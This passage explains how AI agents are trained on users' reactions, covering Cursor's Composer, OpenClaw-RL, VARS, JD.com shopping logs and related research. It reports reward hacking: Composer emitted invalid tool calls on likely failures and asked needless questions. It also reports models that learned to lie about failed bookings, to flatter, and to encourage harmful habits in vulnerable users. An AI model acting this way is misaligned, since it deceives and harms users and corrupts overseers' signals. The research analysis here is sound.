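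Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recommend considering other ways to describe goals, including constraints, logical specifications and measures of risk. A developer who won't accept less security for any gain in speed could state that as a constraint, instead of choosing a penalty and hoping it is large enough.

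## Learning from users' reactions after release

Few users will ever write a reward or a constraint for their assistant, but they do react to what it does. They keep an edit or undo it, say thanks, or ask again. The simplest way to learn from this is to score each reaction and give the score to the action just before it:

$$r_t = \mathrm{score}(y_{t+1})$$

Here $y_{t+1}$ is whatever the user does after the agent's action at step $t$. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable signal that stands in for what the user actually wants. This scheme needs no correct answers and no test suite, so it can cover open-ended work. It rests on three premises:

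1. A higher score means that the user got more of what she wanted.
2. The action that gets the score caused the reaction.
3. The agent can't raise the score by changing the user.

### Training Composer on its users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses reactions to train its coding model, Composer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle that takes about five hours:

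1. Users work with the current version while the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through a set of coding tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

Because the cycle is short, the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour rather than an older version's. The signal is still noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions.

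Cursor compared versions in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These figures come from real users, which is rare in this field, but Cursor gives no margins of error. The first two measures are also close to the reactions that the training rewards, so they show that training changed those reactions but are weaker evidence that the code improved.

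Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first was to write invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded every example that contained one. Suppose the model can do five of ten tasks, and gets 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. Its average score is 0. If it writes invalid calls on four of the five tasks it would have failed, only six examples remain and the average rises to 0.67, even though it still completes only five tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

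The other trick was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so a reply without an edit carried no risk. If a difficult edit has a 40% chance of scoring 1 and a 60% chance of scoring −1, its average reward is −0.2, while a clarifying question gets 0. Composer started asking questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalize asking too often. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward.

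### Three rewards for a robot in a shopping mall

The choice of proxy can change what an agent learns even when the agent doesn't exploit the proxy. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) placed a small robot beside the floor maps of a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, where it gave directions and chatted with visitors. Before each conversation, the robot chose one of six combinations of speaking speed (slow, normal or fast) and style (concise or detailed). The researchers trained it separately on three rewards, with about 480 conversations for each.

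The robot used Thompson sampling. For each way of speaking, it kept a probability distribution over the success rate, defined by two counts, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A success added 1 to $\alpha$ and a failure added 1 to $\beta$. Before each conversation, the robot drew a random success rate from each distribution and used the way of speaking with the highest draw. If both counts start at 1, four successes in five trials give an expected success rate of 5/7, or 71%, and five failures give 1/7, or 14%. The robot then rarely tries the way of speaking that failed five times, but never rules it out.

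| A conversation counted as a success if | Most used | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| the visitor rated it 6 or 7 out of 7 | normal, detailed (50.0%) | normal, concise (63.3%) |
| it ended with a goodbye or thanks | normal, concise (30.8%) | normal, concise (39.2%) |
| it had at least two exchanges | slow, concise (42.4%) | fast, detailed (59.8%) |

Fast, detailed speech shows the difference best. It led to at least two exchanges in 70 of 117 conversations, but when the reward was a proper ending, it failed in all 8 of its conversations. Eight is a small sample, but a style that worked 35% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of failing eight times in a row. The differences at the top of the table are less reliable. Slow, concise speech succeeded 59.6% of the time on the third reward, almost the same as the most successful style. The researchers also tested the rewards on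 two floors and at different times, so the visitors differed too.

Reactions also depended on things the robot couldn't control, such as bystanders. Song and colleagues coded the video of each conversation and found that when the robot spoke concisely, bystanders reduced the chance of a second exchange more if it spoke fast than if it spoke slowly. A bad score could therefore be due to the bystanders as well as the robot's choice.

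### Reading a score and a correction from the same reply

A user's reply often contains more than approval or disapproval. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that run on users' own computers, using two signals from whatever follows each turn. For the evaluative signal, a judge model reads the turn and the response to it, then votes several times for +1, −1 or 0, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the user wrote something like "you should have checked the file first", the judge also condenses the correction into a hint, which is the directive signal.

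To learn from a hint, the program adds it to the original prompt and measures how the model's own probabilities change. For a token $v$, the advantage is

$$A_v = w_v \;\mathrm{clip}\big(\log \pi(v \mid s, h) - \log \pi(v \mid s),\, -C,\, C\big)$$

where $s$ is the original prompt, $h$ the hint, and $C$ a limit on the size of the change. The weight $w_v$ is the token's original probability, rescaled so that the weights of the few most likely tokens add up to 1.

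Suppose the coding assistant is choosing between the words "edit" and "open", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. With the hint in the prompt, these become 0.1 and 0.8. If the calculation covers only these two words and $C$ is 1, "edit" gets an advantage of −0.67 and "open" gets +0.33. The hint identifies which word to change, while a score of −1 would have applied to the whole reply. If there are several possible hints, the program picks the one that changes the model's most likely tokens the least, because hints that change the probabilities drastically make training unstable.

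Wang and colleagues tested the method with language models playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. The table gives the average number of sessions before the agent met a user's preference in its first reply three times in a row. Mem0 and Cognee keep notes and leave the model unchanged.

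| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative signal only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive signal only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly helps. But when each user had a separate model, training was no faster than keeping notes, and notes are easier to undo. The preferences were also simple enough for a program to check, such as a preference for grading responses of at least 100 tokens.

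The method assumes that a reaction concerns the turn just before it. On Friday, the developer's undo would reasonably count against the edit to the configuration file, but it would not count against the assistant's failure to write the note on Monday. The system also excludes from training the turns in which an agent organises its memory, so it could not teach the assistant to write that note.

### Dividing blame between the notes and the reply

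When an agent looks up notes before it replies, a user may complain because it found the wrong notes or because it used the right ones badly. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) use a simple rule to divide responsibility between these two causes. Their system, VARS, leaves the language model unchanged and learns only which notes to show it.

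VARS scores the user's next message by keywords. Words like "incorrect" or "redo" count as −1 and words like "thanks" count up to +1, with a smaller effect if the user has changed the subject. It then multiplies the score by a factor $g$, the share that it attributes to the choice of notes:

| User's reaction | Did the notes resemble the request? | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| strongly negative | no | 0.9 |
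| strongly negative | yes | 0.2 |
| positive | yes | 0.6 |
| positive | no | 0.3 |
| anything else | either | 0.5 |

Each note has a vector $v$ that represents its content, and each user has a vector $z$ that represents which notes have helped her. A note's total score is its relevance to the request plus the product $z \cdot v$. After a reaction, the user's vector changes by

$$\Delta z = \eta \, g\,(\hat r - b)\,(v_{\text{shown}} - \mu)$$

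where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat r$ the keyword score and $b$ the user's average score so far. The last bracket compares the notes the agent saw with $\mu$, the average of all the candidates, weighted by their probability of selection.

Suppose two notes are equally relevant and have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The agent sees the first, and the user replies "incorrect". With $b = 0$ and notes that didn't resemble the request, the update is

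$$\Delta z = \eta \times 0.9 \times (-1) \times (0.5, -0.5) = \eta \times (-0.45,\, 0.45)$$

VARS keeps a long-term vector with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight of 2, and a short-term vector with a learning rate of 0.05 and a weight of 5. The first note's score therefore falls by 0.12 and the second's rises by 0.12, which gives the second note a lead of 0.24. If the notes had resembled the request, $g$ would have been 0.2 and the lead only 0.05. The short-term vector resets at the end of the session, which reduces the lead to 0.018, so one complaint has a noticeable effect for the rest of the session and very little after that.

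The rule could easily attribute Friday's failure to the wrong step if the search returned notes about earlier test failures but missed the instruction about the configuration file. Those notes resemble the developer's request, so VARS would attribute most of the failure to the reply, even though the search caused it. The rule checks whether the returned notes resemble the request, but the note the agent needed may not resemble it.

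In tests with 60 simulated users and 60 sessions each, VARS completed 55.2% of tasks, compared with 54.4% for an agent that wrote a summary after every session. This difference could easily be due to chance. But fewer sessions with VARS ran out of turns (26.4%, compared with 28.8%), and users had to write less (193.6 tokens, compared with 207.5).

Hao and colleagues also recalculated the user vectors from recorded sessions without the blame rule. The vectors became more than five times as long and pointed in quite different directions. They conclude that the rule is critical. It does keep the vectors stable, but they didn't rerun the tasks to see whether users would have been worse off without it. Adding misleading negative keywords changed the vectors' direction even more, so the system also depends heavily on detecting the user's tone correctly.

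### Learning from purchases and follow-up messages

A purchase is more definite than a thank-you. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used logs from a shopping agent on the Chinese retail site JD.com. They first trained a model to rank the product that each customer eventually bought. If it came in position $p$ among the top ten, the reward was

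$$\frac{1}{\log_2(1+p)}$$

This is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. They then trained the shopping model on customers' follow-up messages. Another language model sorted these messages into types, such as explicit criticism, a rejection without a reason, or a new requirement that the agent could have worked out. It discarded messages that changed the subject. The shopping model learned to imitate what it would have written if it had already seen the follow-up, much as in OpenClaw-RL.

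| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Replies that resolved the customer's concern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Follow-up messages | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then follow-up messages | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Purchases mainly improved the ranking, and follow-up messages mainly improved the replies. Only 8% of the follow-ups were explicit criticism, and about two thirds were requirements the agent could have worked out. A system that learned only from explicit criticism would therefore have missed most of the useful information.

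The purchase data leave out every session where the customer bought nothing. They also can't show what she would have bought from a different list, a gap like the unseen rewards in the coin example. All the tests used old logs, so no customer saw the trained agent's recommendations.

The second column of results relies on a language model's judgement, and one published example gives reason to be cautious about it. A customer asked for outfits that could arrive the same day, and the original agent offered several that would arrive the next day. She neither replied nor bought anything, which the researchers count as a complete rejection, though she may simply have left. The trained model recommended what appear to be two of the same outfits and added that they qualified for 30-minute delivery. The judge marked the problem as resolved, but the customer would have been disappointed if the delivery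 claim was false.

### When a reaction reveals a hidden reward

All these methods rely on someone deciding in advance which reactions are good. Interaction-grounded learning tries to avoid this by treating the reaction as indirect evidence of a hidden reward of 0 or 1. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extend it to tasks with several steps and to users who express themselves differently. They prove that an agent can learn a good policy without ever seeing the reward, under conditions that include these:

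1. Given the user's context, the final state and the hidden reward, the reaction doesn't depend on what the agent did.
2. The agent's set of possible decoders includes one that recovers the reward exactly from the reaction, the context and the final state.
3. In each final state, either success is rare but at least one action has a good chance of it, or every action has the same known chance.

The last condition settles which reactions are good. Suppose the agent chooses among $K$ actions at random, and $f(a)$ is the chance that action $a$ succeeds. Someone who sees only the reaction can work out how likely each action was:

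$$P(a \mid y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{f(a)}{\sum_{a'} f(a')} & \text{if the hidden reward is 1}\\[2ex] \dfrac{1-f(a)}{K - \sum_{a'} f(a')} & \text{if it is 0} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the coding assistant tries four ways of reporting a finished change. One always satisfies the developer and the other three never do. She starts a new task when she is satisfied and reopens the file when she isn't. The assistant doesn't know which reaction is good, but it finds that she starts a new task after only one kind of report and reopens the file after the other three. Because it assumes that success is rare, it concludes that starting a new task means success. If three of the four reports had satisfied her, the same reasoning would have led it to adopt the only bad one.

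The proof also gives an upper bound on the total reward the agent loses while it learns. Over $T$ episodes, this bound grows in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, apart from slower-growing factors, so halving the bound on the average loss per episode takes roughly 16 times as many episodes. A product with millions of users could collect that many episodes, but one developer with one assistant could not.

The first condition is also the easiest to break. If a reply can please a user without helping her, her reaction depends on the reply itself as well as on the hidden reward, and the decoder will misclassify flattery as success. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the context of each episode is drawn independently of earlier ones, so their analysis does not cover an agent whose behaviour today changes how the same user reacts tomorrow.

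### Users whom the agent can influence

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users reward harmful behaviour. They took a small language model that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

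| Conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | encourage the habit |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to do it |
| A user asks about politics | agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

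The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking case depends on the user not seeing the failed tool call. The third case tests most directly whether an agent will change a user to get a better score, because the simulated user enjoys the harmful choice and then rates the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic, but argue that a model could find the few people who would react this way.

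They then made only some of the users in the first case easy to manipulate. Their descriptions implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

To see why this earns higher ratings, suppose ordinary users rate good advice 0.8 on average and encouragement 0.1, while the vulnerable 2% rate good advice 0.2 and encouragement 1.0.

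| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.788 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.118 |
| Encouragement for the vulnerable 2% only | 0.804 |

Training will move the agent away from encouraging everyone and towards the targeted policy. The average rises by about 2%, so an A/B test would show a small improvement.

Attempts to prevent this had limited success. Mixing in safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

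The experiment shows that average ratings do little to protect a small group of users, and that an agent can identify that group from the conversation. Because the researchers chose the simulated users' weaknesses, the results can't be used to estimate how common such people are.

### Whose preferences count

For the weaknesses that an agent might exploit, Williams and colleagues cite earlier work by Carroll and others. People's emotions, beliefs and preferences can change, and people see only part of what an agent does. If preferences can change, the reward depends on a user whom the agent helps to shape:

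$$r_t = R(a_t, \theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = g(\theta_t, a_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ represents the user's standards for judging the agent at step $t$, and $g$ describes how the agent's actions change those standards.

Suppose a developer approves of 60% of careful replies and 50% of quick ones. After 20 quick replies, she comes to expect speed and then approves of 80% of quick replies. Over 100 replies, an agent that is always careful gets 60 approvals, while one that is always quick gets $20 \times 0.5 + 80 \times 0.8 = 74$. By her original standards, the quick replies would have gotten only 50. Whether she is better off with quick replies depends on which of her standards should count, the earlier or the later, and we can't determine that from her ratings.

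An agent that looks fewer than 30 replies ahead has no incentive to change her standards, because being quick takes that long to become worthwhile. But looking only a short way ahead also causes problems, since people may approve of something before they discover its harm. Cursor expects its agents to work on longer tasks, where feedback will come less often but cover a complete result. That should expose more bad work. If training also counts later reactions from the same user, it could reward an agent for changing that user's expectations.

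A milder form of the problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased flattery in general.

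Memory could plausibly have this effect in other agents. In the experiment with vulnerable users, the model recognised them from background information in its prompt, and an agent with a memory could collect such information itself. For example, it might note that a developer likes to be told her designs are sound, and using that note might raise the ratings she gives for months. A method that credits notes for later approval would reinforce the note even if her designs were flawed.

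### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but argue that its cheating is more likely to be noticed. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object if the model doesn't help, so each attempt to cheat alerts developers to a problem.

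The argument has some force, because users are the hardest part of the environment to simulate. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions, where the company has to replace a user's patience with a formula. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for the effort $x$ that a solution took, measured in tokens, tool calls and turns:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

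The settings $k$ and $q$ control how quickly the penalty levels off. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the first three units of effort add 2 to the penalty, but three more add only 0.3 when the model has already used 99. This assumes that people mind a delay more when the task is easy, which seems right, but no real user can confirm it in a simulation.

The examples from Composer don't support the argument as well as they might. The needless questions may well have annoyed users, but Cursor discovered the problem by monitoring edit rates. Monitoring also works in simulations. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed that the model had started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal and none of its other tools. Cursor sometimes added new rewards to correct such behaviour.

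Users can expose a failure only if they notice it and mind it. A broken tool call is easy to notice. But a user may give a thumbs-up to a false claim that a flight was booked, and discover the error only at the airport. If that happens two weeks later, a model updated every five hours could already have gone through 67 updates. Users may never complain about flattery, because the people it works on like it.

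A system like Cursor's would have received the developer's Friday undo in time, but only as one more edit that didn't last. If the assistant asked her why she undid the edit, it would learn the rule about the other team's file and could write it down. The reward would have to encourage that question without encouraging the assistant to ask about everything.
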